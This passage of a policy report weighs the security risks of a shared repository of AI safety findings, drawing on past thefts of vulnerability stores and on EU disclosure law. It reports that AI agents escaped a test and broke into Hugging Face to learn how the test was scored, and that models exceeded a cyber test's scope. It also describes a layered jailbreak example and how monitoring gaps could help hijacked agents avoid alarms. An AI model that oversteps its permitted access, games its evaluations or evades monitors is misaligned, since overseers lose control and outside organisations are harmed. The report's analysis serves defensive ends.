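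The information that a jailbreak unlocks may also be available elsewhere. When Anthropic tested the Amazon result, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. On this evidence, leaking the report would have given attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion while its model was suspended, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that developers have incentives to understate severity. However, others can run the same test on public models, which makes the claim more credible than a company's assurance alone.

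### Dangerous-capability results

A dangerous-capability result has up to three parts, which would do very different amounts of harm.

The first is the headline score. UK AISI publishes many of these. It reported that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, and that every leading model it tested outperformed human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It withheld the models' names and the details of high-risk tasks. An attacker can learn from such a score that a model is worth trying, which is an attention hazard, but not how to use it. The hazard is greater when the score is for a named model whose abilities are not yet public, because it gives spies a reason to target that developer.

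The second part is the elicitation method, which is the tools, instructions and software that testers put around a model to bring out its full ability. UK AISI spent two weeks on this for one model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also needed about 13% as many tokens (units of text processed) to reach a 25% success rate. A thief with the full method would save the two weeks and much of the computing.

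Developers cannot patch an elicitation method, because it makes the model better at its work rather than exploiting a flaw, and the same techniques help legitimate users. The advantage it gives can also last. On a public test of software engineering, UK AISI found that a new model with only basic tools had never matched the previous generation's model with the best tools. The gap had begun to narrow by 2025, for reasons UK AISI couldn't determine.

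The third part consists of transcripts of the test itself, which may include answers that the public version of the model would refuse to give. In one UK AISI study, people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet. A transcript from such a test could contain a usable plan, and a thief could see from the testers' grades which plans were good. The grades would therefore remove some of the protection that a model's mistakes normally provide. Anthropic's scale gives a jailbreak a lower score if an attacker needs expert knowledge to separate the good outputs from the bad, and a thief with graded transcripts would not need that knowledge.

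Transcripts like these remain dangerous after the developer retrains the model or adds a classifier, because anyone who has already copied a correct set of instructions can still use it. They lose their value only when the information becomes common knowledge or society has better defences against the harm.

Developers already separate out sensitive details when they publish. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an internal document with company secrets, unfinished analyses and "information that could enable threat actors" removed. A steward could receive a redacted document like this for most purposes, but members trying to reproduce a result would need more.

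### Misbehaviour reports

The most obvious harm from a leaked misbehaviour report is embarrassment. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test. Testers had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another company. OpenAI did not name that company when it disclosed the episode, but a leak of the full report would presumably identify it.

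A leak that embarrasses a company does a different kind of harm from one that helps an attacker. If customers learn that a company's safety controls are poor, the company loses but the customers may gain. Bostrom similarly notes that the police finding out where a criminal is counts as a hazard only from the criminal's point of view. But companies that expect embarrassing leaks will send the repository's steward less information.

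The details can help attackers more directly, because they show what a developer's monitors miss. An attacker who has jailbroken an AI agent could use them to keep the agent from setting off alarms. A developer may close a hole in a test environment within days, but a general weakness in monitoring can last much longer, because fixing it requires changing how the developer monitors all its models.

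Some misbehaviour reports would also describe attacks on outsiders. A complete log of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July would probably show how to get into a real company's systems. The log's danger would depend on how quickly Hugging Face closed the gaps, which neither OpenAI nor a steward controls. Other organisations might have had the same gaps without knowing about the incident.

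Most misbehaviour reports, such as the one about the visa applications, will contain nothing like this, but a very long log can have a few harmful details in the middle.

### A proposal for government institutes

The UK and US AI safety institutes (AISIs) joined an international network with those of other countries. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) considered what the two should pass on to the other members and tried to sort AI safety information by how risky it is to share.

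The proposed test has two parts, which apply to information that would be useful to share. Is it commercially sensitive, and could a leak advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security? If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it. If either answer is yes, they should withhold it from the network, though they might share it with a trusted ally. Unclear cases depend on national priorities. Thurnherr sorts the information like this:

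| Group | Information |
|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for testing and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Preliminary research; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed testing methods; results of tests done after a model's release; results of earlier tests, once the model is out |
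| "High trust": don't share by default | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; test results before a model's release; early access to models; model weights and other company secrets |

The findings in the gray area are hard to judge for different reasons. Sharing preliminary research could save other institutes from duplicating work, but the research might include techniques that make models more capable. Forecasts help governments prepare, but they might also give a criminal a reason to break into a particular model. Detailed testing methods would let more institutes run good tests, but a leak could help someone draw out the dangerous abilities the tests look for. Whether to share test results depends largely on how detailed they are and whether sharing them would make companies trust the institutes less.

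Thurnherr's categories are a useful start for a steward, but they group testing methods with test results. A published score gives attackers little, whereas an elicitation method could help them for a long time. Thurnherr accepts that future work should divide the categories more finely. The proposal also has no category for jailbreaks, and its treatment of timing doesn't suit them. Test results become easier to share once a model is released, partly because rivals can no longer learn about it early, but a jailbreak becomes more dangerous because the public can then use the model.

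### One jailbreak report in five layers

The risk from a leak changes with the level of detail. In an invented example, testers discover that the school's homework assistant will write a finished essay if a pupil puts the request in a spreadsheet. The assistant's filter skips most of the spreadsheet, but the model reads all of it. Two other companies' assistants have the same gap.

| Layer of the report | What an attacker gets | What a defender gets |
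|---|---|---|
| 1. A weakness of this class exists: uploaded files can get past some assistants' filters | A place to start looking, which many would have tried anyway | A reason to test how their own product handles files |
| 2. Reach and severity: three named assistants will write essays on any subject | A list of targets and a reason to keep trying | A sense of urgency, and the names of the companies that need to act |
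| 3. Cause: the filter skips most of a spreadsheet | Enough for a skilled person to rebuild the jailbreak | Enough for an engineer to find and close the gap |
| 4. Recipe: how to arrange the file, and how often this works | Enough for someone with modest skills, after some trial and error | Ideas for testing variations |
| 5. Exact prompts, files and logs | A working jailbreak that anyone can copy | A way to check the fix, and examples for training a classifier |

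Layers 1 and 2 could make up an *index entry*, a short description of a finding without its payload. Layers 4 and 5 are payload. Layer 3 is harder to place because it may be as useful to a skilled attacker as the recipe. Layer 2 can also be dangerous while the weakness is live, because the names of the affected companies save an attacker a lot of searching. A steward might therefore list the severity without the names.

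In this example, defenders get most of what they need from the first three layers because the testers know the cause, an ordinary engineering mistake in the filter. With many jailbreaks, testers can see that an odd piece of wording works but can't explain why, so there is no useful layer 3. Other developers may then need the exact prompts to find out whether they have the problem and to train a classifier against it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, reduces the risk and tests again, and the first and last steps are much easier with the original input. Members may therefore most need the exact prompts for the jailbreaks that are hardest to explain.

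0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects reports of AI weaknesses, publishes findings at two levels of detail. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) explains that most records in its weekly dataset give only the type of weakness, the model affected, the researcher's name and a summary of the risk. A small set of approved records also includes the prompts, the model's responses, variations for different industries and patterns for detecting the attack. The whole dataset is public, so 0DIN depends on reviewers to choose records that are safe to release in full. A steward that restricted who could read its findings could share more, and could release different levels of detail at different times.

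The prompts and files in the fifth layer become nearly useless once all three companies have fixed their filters, but the essays in the logs stay as useful as before. That doesn't matter for homework, but if the assistant had been explaining how to make a weapon, the logs would still be dangerous after the jailbreak stopped working. Checking a fix would rarely require keeping the logs.

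## Who has broken into stores of this kind, and how?

Thieves and leakers have taken lists of unfixed flaws from software companies, hacking tools from two intelligence agencies, and a huge set of diplomatic cables. None of these stores held AI findings, but each kept a lot of sensitive material in one place where people could work with it, as a steward would.

### Outside intruders

In 2013, Microsoft discovered that a skilled hacking group had broken into its internal database of bugs in its own software. Menn (2017) reported the breach for Reuters in *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013*, based on interviews with five former employees. The database described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other widely used programs. The former employees thought Microsoft had probably fixed the flaws within months, but the hackers could have used them against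 governments and companies in the meantime.

Nobody has shown whether the hackers used the stolen information. Microsoft reviewed break-ins at other organisations from around that time and found no evidence that anyone had, but three of the five former employees said the company had too little data to be sure. Microsoft then separated the database from its corporate network and required two forms of authentication to open it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Kept Quiet About 2013 Bug Database Hack*, the same group had also attacked Apple, Facebook and Twitter, and Microsoft downplayed the breach in its public statement at the time.

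An AI developer could check for misuse more easily than Microsoft, which had to look for traces on other organisations' computers. People use most leading models through the developer's own servers, so after a theft the developer could search its records for the stolen prompts. Those records wouldn't help if the thief had taken a transcript with usable weapons instructions, or a jailbreak for a model that people run on their own machines.

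Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published far more detail about a similar theft. Most of Bugzilla, its bug-tracking system, is public, but only certain users can open reports of security flaws. An intruder got into one of those users' accounts with a stolen password. The user had apparently used the same password on another website, where a breach exposed it. The intruder had access from September 2014 at the latest, possibly from September 2013, and was still reading reports in the summer of 2015.

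Bugzilla's logs showed exactly which reports the intruder had opened and when. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) lists 185 non-public ones, of which 110 were confidential for reasons other than software security and 22 described minor flaws. The other 53 described severe flaws:

| When Mozilla fixed the flaw | Severe flaws |
|---|---|
| Before the intruder read about it | 43 |
| Less than 7 days afterwards | 2 |
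| Between 7 and 36 days afterwards | 5 |
| 131, 157 and 335 days afterwards | 3 |

About 19% of the severe flaws were therefore live when the intruder read about them. This is one of the few real measurements of the live share, to which the expected loss from theft was proportional in the invented example of five developers. The three slowest fixes account for at least three quarters of the total time that the intruder knew of severe flaws Mozilla had not yet fixed. But the only flaw known to have been exploited was in the middle group. Mozilla believed that the attacker used the stolen information in this attack, which collected private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site.

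Firefox also had one team that could fix every flaw in the list. A jailbreak may need fixing at several companies, so the share of findings in a steward's store that are still exploitable could easily be higher than 19%.

The intruder's long stay made this theft worse, because someone with a working password can read each new report as it arrives, when the flaw it describes is most likely to still be exploitable. Most of a single copy of the store may soon be out of date. Mozilla responded by requiring two-factor authentication for users with access to security reports, reducing the number of those users, limiting what each could see and auditing them more closely.

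The most recent of the three thefts lasted longest. F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect network traffic. Its customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, F5 disclosed that it had learned on 9 August 2025 of a nation-state intruder with "long-term, persistent access". The intruder had taken parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was working on. Some of the stolen files also contained configuration details for a small percentage of customers.

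Insurance Journal (2025) published a fuller account from unnamed people whom F5 had briefed. They said that Chinese state-backed hackers entered F5's systems in late 2023 through the company's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against F5's own guidelines for customers. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless. After establishing themselves, the hackers did almost nothing for more than a year. One source called this a common tactic, because many companies delete their expensive security logs after about a year, and with them the record of how an intruder got in.

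F5 disclosed the intrusion on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. The US Justice Department had decided in September that disclosure should wait. On the day F5 went public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive that gave agencies a week to patch. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes the directive as calling the intruder "an imminent threat to federal networks". CISA was worried about the source code as well as the list of flaws, since the hackers could study the code to find weaknesses that F5 didn't know about. According to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no sign at that point that customers' networks had been affected.

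One of the flaws F5 published that day seemed only to let attackers disrupt a BIG-IP system. In March 2026 F5 learned that it let them run their own code on the system, and raised its severity score to 9.8 out of 10. Attackers were already using it. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) says that they "appear to have used the stolen data", but Beazley, a security firm, gives no evidence for the link. The attackers could also have studied the patch, which had been public since October. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) notes that F5's advisory doesn't give the date of the first attack, so it is unclear whether the theft led to the attacks.

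F5's engineers had underrated the flaw for at least five months. A steward that guarded its findings according to their severity would make the same kind of mistake and give some of its most dangerous findings only the protection meant for minor ones. This seems especially likely for misbehaviour reports with long logs.

The F5 case differs from a central repository of AI findings in two ways. F5's patch worked, but customers had to install it, and those who were slow to do so remained exposed. When an AI developer improves the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, every user gets the change at once. On the other hand, F5's list covered only its own products, while a steward's list would cover several companies.

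The intruders' method is more relevant, because they got in through a product of the company they were stealing from. If a steward used a member's model to sort its reports, its store would contain working jailbreaks for the model reading them.

### Insiders

HackerOne is more like the steward of such a repository than any software company is. Independent researchers send it reports of flaws in other companies' products, and its staff check the reports before passing them on. In 2022 one of those staff copied confidential reports and tried to collect rewards for them.

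Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022) describes how the employee approached HackerOne's customers with flaws that other people had found. HackerOne's investigation, which TechTarget quotes, found that the employee had used the alias "rzlr" to submit duplicates "to those same customers for personal gain". The employee didn't sell the reports to criminals but took them to the companies that needed to fix the flaws, so the direct victims were the researchers who had found the flaws first and the customers who paid twice.

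The HackerOne employee had access to the database from 4 April to 23 June 2022 and contacted seven customers, according to The Stack. HackerOne discovered this only after a customer asked on 22 June about a suspicious report that closely matched one it had already received. Researchers often find the same software flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this explained the match. HackerOne then traced the alias behind the report to its employee and cut off access by the next day.

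The employee was caught because they approached the victims. If they had quietly sold the reports to a criminal group instead, no customer would have seen a duplicate, and the theft might have gone on for much longer.

The same fraud would work against a steward, because AI developers also pay rewards for jailbreaks. It might be easier to spot, because a jailbreak can be worded in many ways and two strangers are unlikely to write the same long prompt, whereas two researchers who examine the same faulty line of code will describe the same flaw. A thief could reword the prompt to avoid detection, though it might then stop working.

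The CIA lost much more to Joshua Schulte, a software developer at its Center for Cyber Intelligence, which built hacking tools on a separate computer network. For a time, he also administered one of the servers. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes what he did, based on court documents and trial evidence.

In March 2016, after a dispute with a colleague, managers moved Schulte to another branch. In April he used his administrator privileges to regain control of a project he had lost. The agency noticed, warned him and transferred the developers' administrator privileges to another division. But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on a server before losing his privileges, and nobody closed it. On the evening of 20 April, after his colleagues had left, he used the session to restore his access, broke into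 the backups and copied the archives of the Center's tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

He sent the files to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The CIA learned of the theft only then, nearly 11 months after it happened. According to the Justice Department, the leak cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars, damaged its ability to collect intelligence and put its staff at risk.

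The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), a partly redacted internal review, describes the causes of the leak. Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments, so people working on one could reach others. Staff shared administrator passwords. The network had no effective controls on removable media such as USB sticks, did not monitor what users did, and kept old material available indefinitely. It nevertheless met every agency requirement at the time. The reviewers attributed these weaknesses to a culture that too often favoured creativity and collaboration over security.

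Without monitoring, the agency also couldn't work out what it had lost. The review's estimate ranges from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. Mozilla could list the 185 reports its intruder had opened and deal with the ten that mattered most. A steward in the CIA's position would have to assume that every finding had leaked, and every member would have to rush out fixes for all of them at once. The Center had also failed to prepare measures to limit the damage if its tools were exposed.

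The review contains one piece of evidence that better protection helped. The Center kept the final versions of its tools in a better-guarded folder called Gold. The reviewers concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have Gold, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when Gold held newer, easier-to-use ones. But Gold was also several terabytes, which made it harder to steal, so the extra protection may not be what kept it safe. The Justice Department later described the theft as covering the "entire" development archives, without mentioning Gold.

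The CIA's tools differ from most AI findings because they were finished products built for use against real targets. They were valuable as long as the targets didn't know about them, so publication destroyed much of their value to the CIA. A steward would lose much less from publication itself, since it aims to make findings useless by getting them fixed. Elicitation methods, which developers can't patch, are the closest match to the CIA's tools.

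The Foreign Service Journal (2011) traced the leak of the US diplomatic cables to a different weakness, a link between State Department and Defense Department systems. The 9/11 Commission had recommended that US agencies share more of their secrets with each other, and a 2004 law required them to. In 2006 the State Department set up Net-Centric Diplomacy, a database of its reporting, and connected it to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret material. The Defense Department had asked for the documents as a resource for the military, according to Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*.

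Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, claimed to have downloaded 250,000 cables, and WikiLeaks published cables from the collection in 2010. At a Senate hearing the following March, Senator Collins asked why Manning could open cables about countries that had nothing to do with the Iraq war. Tom Ferguson, a senior Defense intelligence official, replied that the department had wanted military users to have quick access to any database. "We took a risk," he said (Route Fifty, *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks*, 2011). The department had started adding controls on removable media to its computers in the US in 2008, but found this harder in Iraq, where it had a mix of equipment.

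The State Department had entrusted its cables to a network whose security it didn't control. emptywheel's critical blog post *One Year After Collateral Murder Release, DOD's Networks Are Still Glaring Security* argues that State deserved almost none of the blame. By then, State could track who was opening its data and where, while Defense was at least a year from being able to do so across its own system. A developer that sends findings to a steward also takes the risk of relying on security it doesn't control. Similarly, partners who get early warning of a software flaw can leak it.

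The cables mostly revealed what diplomats had said and whom they had talked to, and a reader couldn't use them to break into anything. So their leak is a reasonable guide to what would happen if a steward's ordinary misbehaviour reports leaked, but a poor guide to a leak of jailbreaks that still work.

The reaction to the leak may matter more for a steward. The State Department stopped sending cables to the shared Defense database, as Serbu reported from the hearing, and moved Net-Centric Diplomacy to the network for top-secret material. Lieberman and Collins worried that the agencies would go back to hoarding information. The law required these agencies to share, but AI developers in a voluntary scheme could leave after a leak, which would end the benefits of sharing even if the stolen findings did little harm.

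### A state's stock of flaws

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected software flaws and built tools that exploited them. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published some of those tools. How the group got them is still not publicly known. Silicon UK reported that attackers used the published flaws and code in May and June 2017 to spread the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry's victims included hospitals in the UK.

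The victims had nothing to do with the NSA or the theft. Publication made the tools available to anyone, so the thieves didn't carry out all the harm themselves, and at least two separate attacks followed within weeks. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the loss to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen, and blamed the NSA for "the damage to civilians that comes from hoarding these vulnerabilities". Reuters revealed a few months later that Microsoft had lost its own list of unfixed flaws in 2013.

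The practice Smith complained about is the main difference between the NSA's store and a steward's. The NSA kept flaws secret so that it could use them, which left the affected software unrepaired for as long as they stayed secret. A steward would collect findings to repair models, although a government steward might be tempted to keep some for its own use, which would start to make its store like the NSA's.

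WannaCry is also a poor guide to what a stolen jailbreak could do. Malicious software can spread between computers without anyone's help, whereas a jailbreak gets its user help from a model, usually through an account that the developer can close. The NSA case is a better guide to stolen material that works without the developer's servers, such as attack code that a model wrote during a test or the log of a real break-in.

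### AI contractors and AI agents

Some outside suppliers already hold material from several AI companies. Mercor, a contractor that serves several rival AI developers, suffered a breach in 2026. A single break-in at such a supplier may expose more than one developer, as it could at a central repository. Keeping findings out of a central repository therefore doesn't guarantee that they stay separate. Developers that hire the same outside testers or data suppliers may already have put sensitive material in one place, without the security rules that members would demand from a repository's steward.

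The intruders in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were OpenAI's AI agents, which had escaped from a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

A repository of AI findings could attract a new kind of intruder, an AI agent trying to learn how its developer tests and scores it. Such an agent would find few better sources than a store of test methods, grades and monitoring records. It might break in only to do better on a test, without being hostile to anyone or wanting the jailbreaks, and still copy dangerous material or leave the store open to other intruders.

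The evidence for this is one incident and METR's cautious interpretation of why it happened. The agents were seeking information about the test they were taking, and most of a steward's archive would be irrelevant to any particular test. But the risk is more than a guess, because the agents did attack an outside organisation's systems, and a steward would hold far more evaluation information than most organisations do.

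AI systems could also be insiders. If the steward used agents to sort reports, or if members' agents fetched findings and tested fixes, those agents would have legitimate access, as Schulte and the HackerOne employee did at first. An agent that went beyond its instructions could copy findings much faster than either of them, though it would probably leave a more complete record if the steward logged every step.

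### A store that has protected its contributors

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the drafters of SAFE used as a model, has collected reports of near misses and unsafe situations since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators submit them voluntarily, and NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* puts the total at more than two million. In an earlier summary, when the total was 1.4 million, NASA stated that the system had never revealed the identity of anyone who reported.

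The system protects people by separating reporters' identities from their accounts of what happened. Before sharing a report, NASA's analysts remove the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify them. The identity strip, the part of the form that identifies the reporter, goes back only to the reporter as proof of filing, according to AOPA, an association of US aircraft owners and pilots. Reporters need that proof because filing can spare them a penalty. The rest of the report goes into a database that anyone can search, so a thief who copied the database would get nothing new.

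The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, also promised in *Advisory Circular 00-46D* not to seek the reporters' identities, and said that NASA would not release them. The circular records more than 30 years without a breach of confidentiality.

NASA and the FAA both have an interest in saying that the system is safe, and a theft that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in their record. But people who file reports would have a strong reason to complain if the FAA had used their confidential reports to punish them, and pilots have kept filing for half a century.

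An AI steward could copy part of this. In an ordinary misbehaviour report, the sensitive part is usually the company's name, as the pilot's name is in aviation, and removing it would make a leak less embarrassing. This would work less well than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of leading AI developers. Even without a name, readers could identify the company behind a report about a model with unusual abilities or an incident that had already reached the press.

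Removing names doesn't make a jailbreak prompt less dangerous, because it works just as well for a thief who doesn't know who found it. The steward also needs to keep its record of which members have fixed each weakness. NASA can often do without that kind of information, because its main products are general warnings and research. It has issued more than 6,000 safety alerts, or about one for every 230 of the 1.4 million reports.

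### Why these cases give no rate of theft

The public found out about these thefts in very different ways, and often late:

| Store | Time before the owner noticed | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's bug database | Not reported | Former employees told Reuters four years later |
| Mozilla's bug tracker | At least 9 months, possibly almost 2 years | Mozilla announced it |
| F5's undisclosed flaws | Nearly 2 years | F5 filed a report with the securities regulator |
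| HackerOne's reports | Under 12 weeks | HackerOne published an incident report |
| The CIA's tools | Nearly 11 months | WikiLeaks published them |

The public also learned that the cables and the NSA's tools had been taken because someone published them. A spy who wants to use stolen findings secretly has every reason not to publish them. The CIA's reviewers wrote that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". The public would probably not know about the Microsoft theft if five people hadn't talked to a reporter. The known cases therefore leave out some thefts, probably including the most professional ones.

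They also leave out the stores that were never broken into. Nearly every large software company keeps a list of unfixed flaws, and most have never been in the news for losing it. NASA is unusual in advertising its system's clean record, because the people who file reports need to trust it.

These two gaps push an estimate of the theft rate in opposite directions. Suppose the seven thefts from Microsoft, Mozilla, F5, HackerOne, the CIA, the State Department and the NSA were the only ones to become public in the 16 years from 2010 to 2025. If 100 comparable stores existed throughout, thieves got into about 0.4% of them a year. If there were only 20, the figure is about 2.2%. If only one theft in five becomes public, the two figures rise to about 2.2% and 11%. Nobody knows how many such stores exist or what share of thefts stays secret, so the plausible range is about 0.4% to 11% a year. That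 range includes both rates assumed in the invented example, 2% for a steward and 5% for a developer.

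## Could the steward or a government misuse the findings?

The steward can read everything in the repository without breaking in, and a government may be able to get a copy by demanding one. Either could use the findings for something other than fixing models.

The steward has a conflict of interest if it, its parent body or its government wants to exploit the weaknesses it is supposed to help fix. Suppose a steward learns of an input that makes an AI agent ignore its operator, and a foreign ministry uses that agent to sort its mail. The agent's developers would want to fix the weakness as soon as possible, but a spy agency would want the fix delayed so that it could exploit the weakness.

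The agency could copy the finding and use it until the fix arrives, which mainly harms the people it spies on. It could also persuade the steward to withhold the finding so that the weakness stays open for longer. That would leave everyone who uses the agent exposed to other attackers.

In 2023, security experts and EU lawmakers disagreed about the risk that a steward or government could misuse findings about software flaws. The law that followed now has a working reporting system.

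### What the experts objected to

*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) describes the Act as setting security requirements for practically all networked IT products. The Act's draft gave software makers 24 hours to tell government agencies about a flaw that attackers were exploiting. Makers can rarely fix a flaw that quickly, so the agencies would have steadily received reports of unfixed flaws.

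Eleven digital rights and open-source organisations objected in June 2023, in EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023). In October, security experts wrote to EU officials and the Spanish government. EFF, a US digital rights group that joined them, counted 56, from organisations such as Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, hosts their letter as *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). The experts wrote that dozens of agencies would have a real-time database of unfixed flaws, which would be "a tempting target for malicious actors". They raised three objections.

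Agencies might use the reported flaws for intelligence or surveillance. The draft didn't restrict offensive use, and the experts wrote that almost no EU country had a transparent way of overseeing such use. They gave no example of an agency taking a flaw from a reporting scheme and using it. The NSA's collection shows that a government may leave flaws unfixed for its own purposes, but not that it would take them from a scheme meant to get them fixed.

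Criminals or foreign spies might steal the flaws from the agencies. The evidence for this risk is stronger, since both the NSA and the CIA have lost hacking tools. The experts also argued that a skilled person could reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists. As with a jailbreak, this depends on how much detail the report includes.

Software makers might become less willing to hear from outside researchers if each report set off many government notifications, and researchers might stop reporting flaws. The experts also worried that a researcher's own test of a flaw could count as exploitation and trigger the 24-hour notification deadline.

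The experts wanted lawmakers to delete the reporting rule or change it in four ways. The revised rule would ban agencies from using or sharing reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes. Makers would not have to report a flaw until a fix was public, and would then have 72 hours to do so. Good-faith research would be exempt. The law would also use ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard on disclosing flaws, as its baseline.

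The organisations that wrote in June asked for a similar ban and for protection of researchers. They also wanted the law to keep technical details of unfixed flaws out of the reports, give makers a reasonable time to fix a flaw (they called 90 days typical) and restrict access to people who needed it. They warned that other countries might copy the rule, and that some of those countries could have less oversight of their spies than the EU.

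### The case for reporting quickly

If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, keeping it secret until a fix is ready mainly hides it from the people who could defend against it. The EU's lawmakers made a version of this argument in the Act's introduction. Because most of the products are sold throughout the EU, they wanted an exploited flaw in any of them treated as a threat to the whole market. Early reports would help national response teams protect essential services. Juhan Lepassaar, who runs ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, made the same general case when the reporting system opened.

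The experts replied that agencies could not use this information to protect anyone, and that the Act already required makers to fix flaws without delay. So the two sides disagreed about how much a government team can do before a fix exists. An early report could be very valuable if the team can tell a hospital to disconnect a vulnerable device, but if the team can only wait for the maker to fix the flaw, the report just creates more copies of secret information.

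The experts' preferred rule would have removed most of the benefit, because a report sent after the fix can't warn anyone during the dangerous period. But their concern about the number of copies was reasonable. Suppose 27 national teams and ENISA all held a report, and thieves had an independent 1% chance of breaking into each organisation in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year would be about 25%. The 1% is invented, but it shows how a small risk at each organisation can become a substantial risk across 28 of them.

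### What the final law requires

The final Act kept the 24-hour deadline. It also kept the limit to flaws that attackers are exploiting, so a maker doesn't have to report a serious flaw that nobody is known to have used. A legal summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, explains what makers must send and when:

| Deadline for an exploited flaw | What the maker must send |
|---|---|
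| 24 hours after becoming aware of the exploitation | An early warning that lists, at a minimum, the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | General information, a first assessment, any steps that users can take, and how sensitive the maker thinks the information is |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A final report with substantive detail on the flaw, its severity and its effects |

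Makers don't have to send the most detailed report until there is a fix or workaround. Until then, the system mostly holds something closer to a brief entry about the flaw than to a working exploit. This partly addresses the experts' concern about theft, though an attacker could still use the entry to work out where to look.

A maker sends its report to the national response team in the EU country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. ENISA normally gets the report at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, and gives some of the information to the regulators who enforce product rules. A report on a widely sold product could reach all 27 countries, so the experts were right to expect dozens of recipients.

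Two exceptions reduce the number. Under Article 16(2), the first team can delay passing a report to other countries for cybersecurity reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when it may do so. The risks of sharing must outweigh the benefits, and restrictions on how recipients handle the report must not be enough to solve the problem. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

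- The maker expects to have a fix or workaround within 72 hours. If it doesn't arrive in time, the team has to share the report.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an attack.
- The team can share part of the report, and that part is enough for other countries to protect themselves.
- The team is acting as a go-between for a researcher and a maker who have not yet agreed to disclosure.

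The Commission accepted that, in rare cases, a report could let even people with limited skills and resources build an attack without further research. This is a narrower and probably more accurate version of the experts' claim about reconstruction.

A team can also withhold a report from one country if that country's team has been breached or seems unable to keep the information confidential. The Commission's examples include a serious lack of resources and reliance on outdated software. If the reporting platform is breached, teams can stop sharing through it until ENISA has restored its security.

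The other exception limits ENISA to a partial report in "particularly exceptional circumstances". The maker must state that one of three conditions applies: attackers are known to have exploited the flaw in only one country; sharing the report would harm that country's essential interests; or sharing it would create an imminent, high risk. ENISA learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack and that the maker has raised security grounds. If ENISA suspects a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend that the first team share the full report, but it can't order this.

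### Early experience with the platform

ENISA opened the reporting platform on 11 September 2026, the day the duty to report took effect. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, makers using the first version have to type each report into a web form and can't yet submit voluntary reports, including reports of near misses.

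As of 15 October, ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) did not give the number of reports received. The problems it mentions are minor, such as a counter that can show a report as overdue before the 72 hours are up. The public may not get a systematic account until ENISA's first required report on trends, due by September 2028.

The Act requires ENISA to work with the national teams on security specifications, including strict need-to-know sharing of flaws that have no fix. ENISA's public answer on security is much more general. It covers testing before launch with national teams and selected makers, plans for further tests, and a duty to tell national teams and the Commission about any breach, but not how the platform stores reports or how many people at each national team can open them. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, ENISA also hired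 a contractor to help develop the platform, so makers have to trust that contractor too.

### Which objections did the law meet?

| What the critics wanted | What the final law does | Was the request met? |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on intelligence, surveillance and offensive use | The articles on handling reports (15 to 17) contain no such ban | No |
| No report until there is a fix | Early reports are still compulsory, but the most detailed one comes after a fix or workaround | Mostly no |
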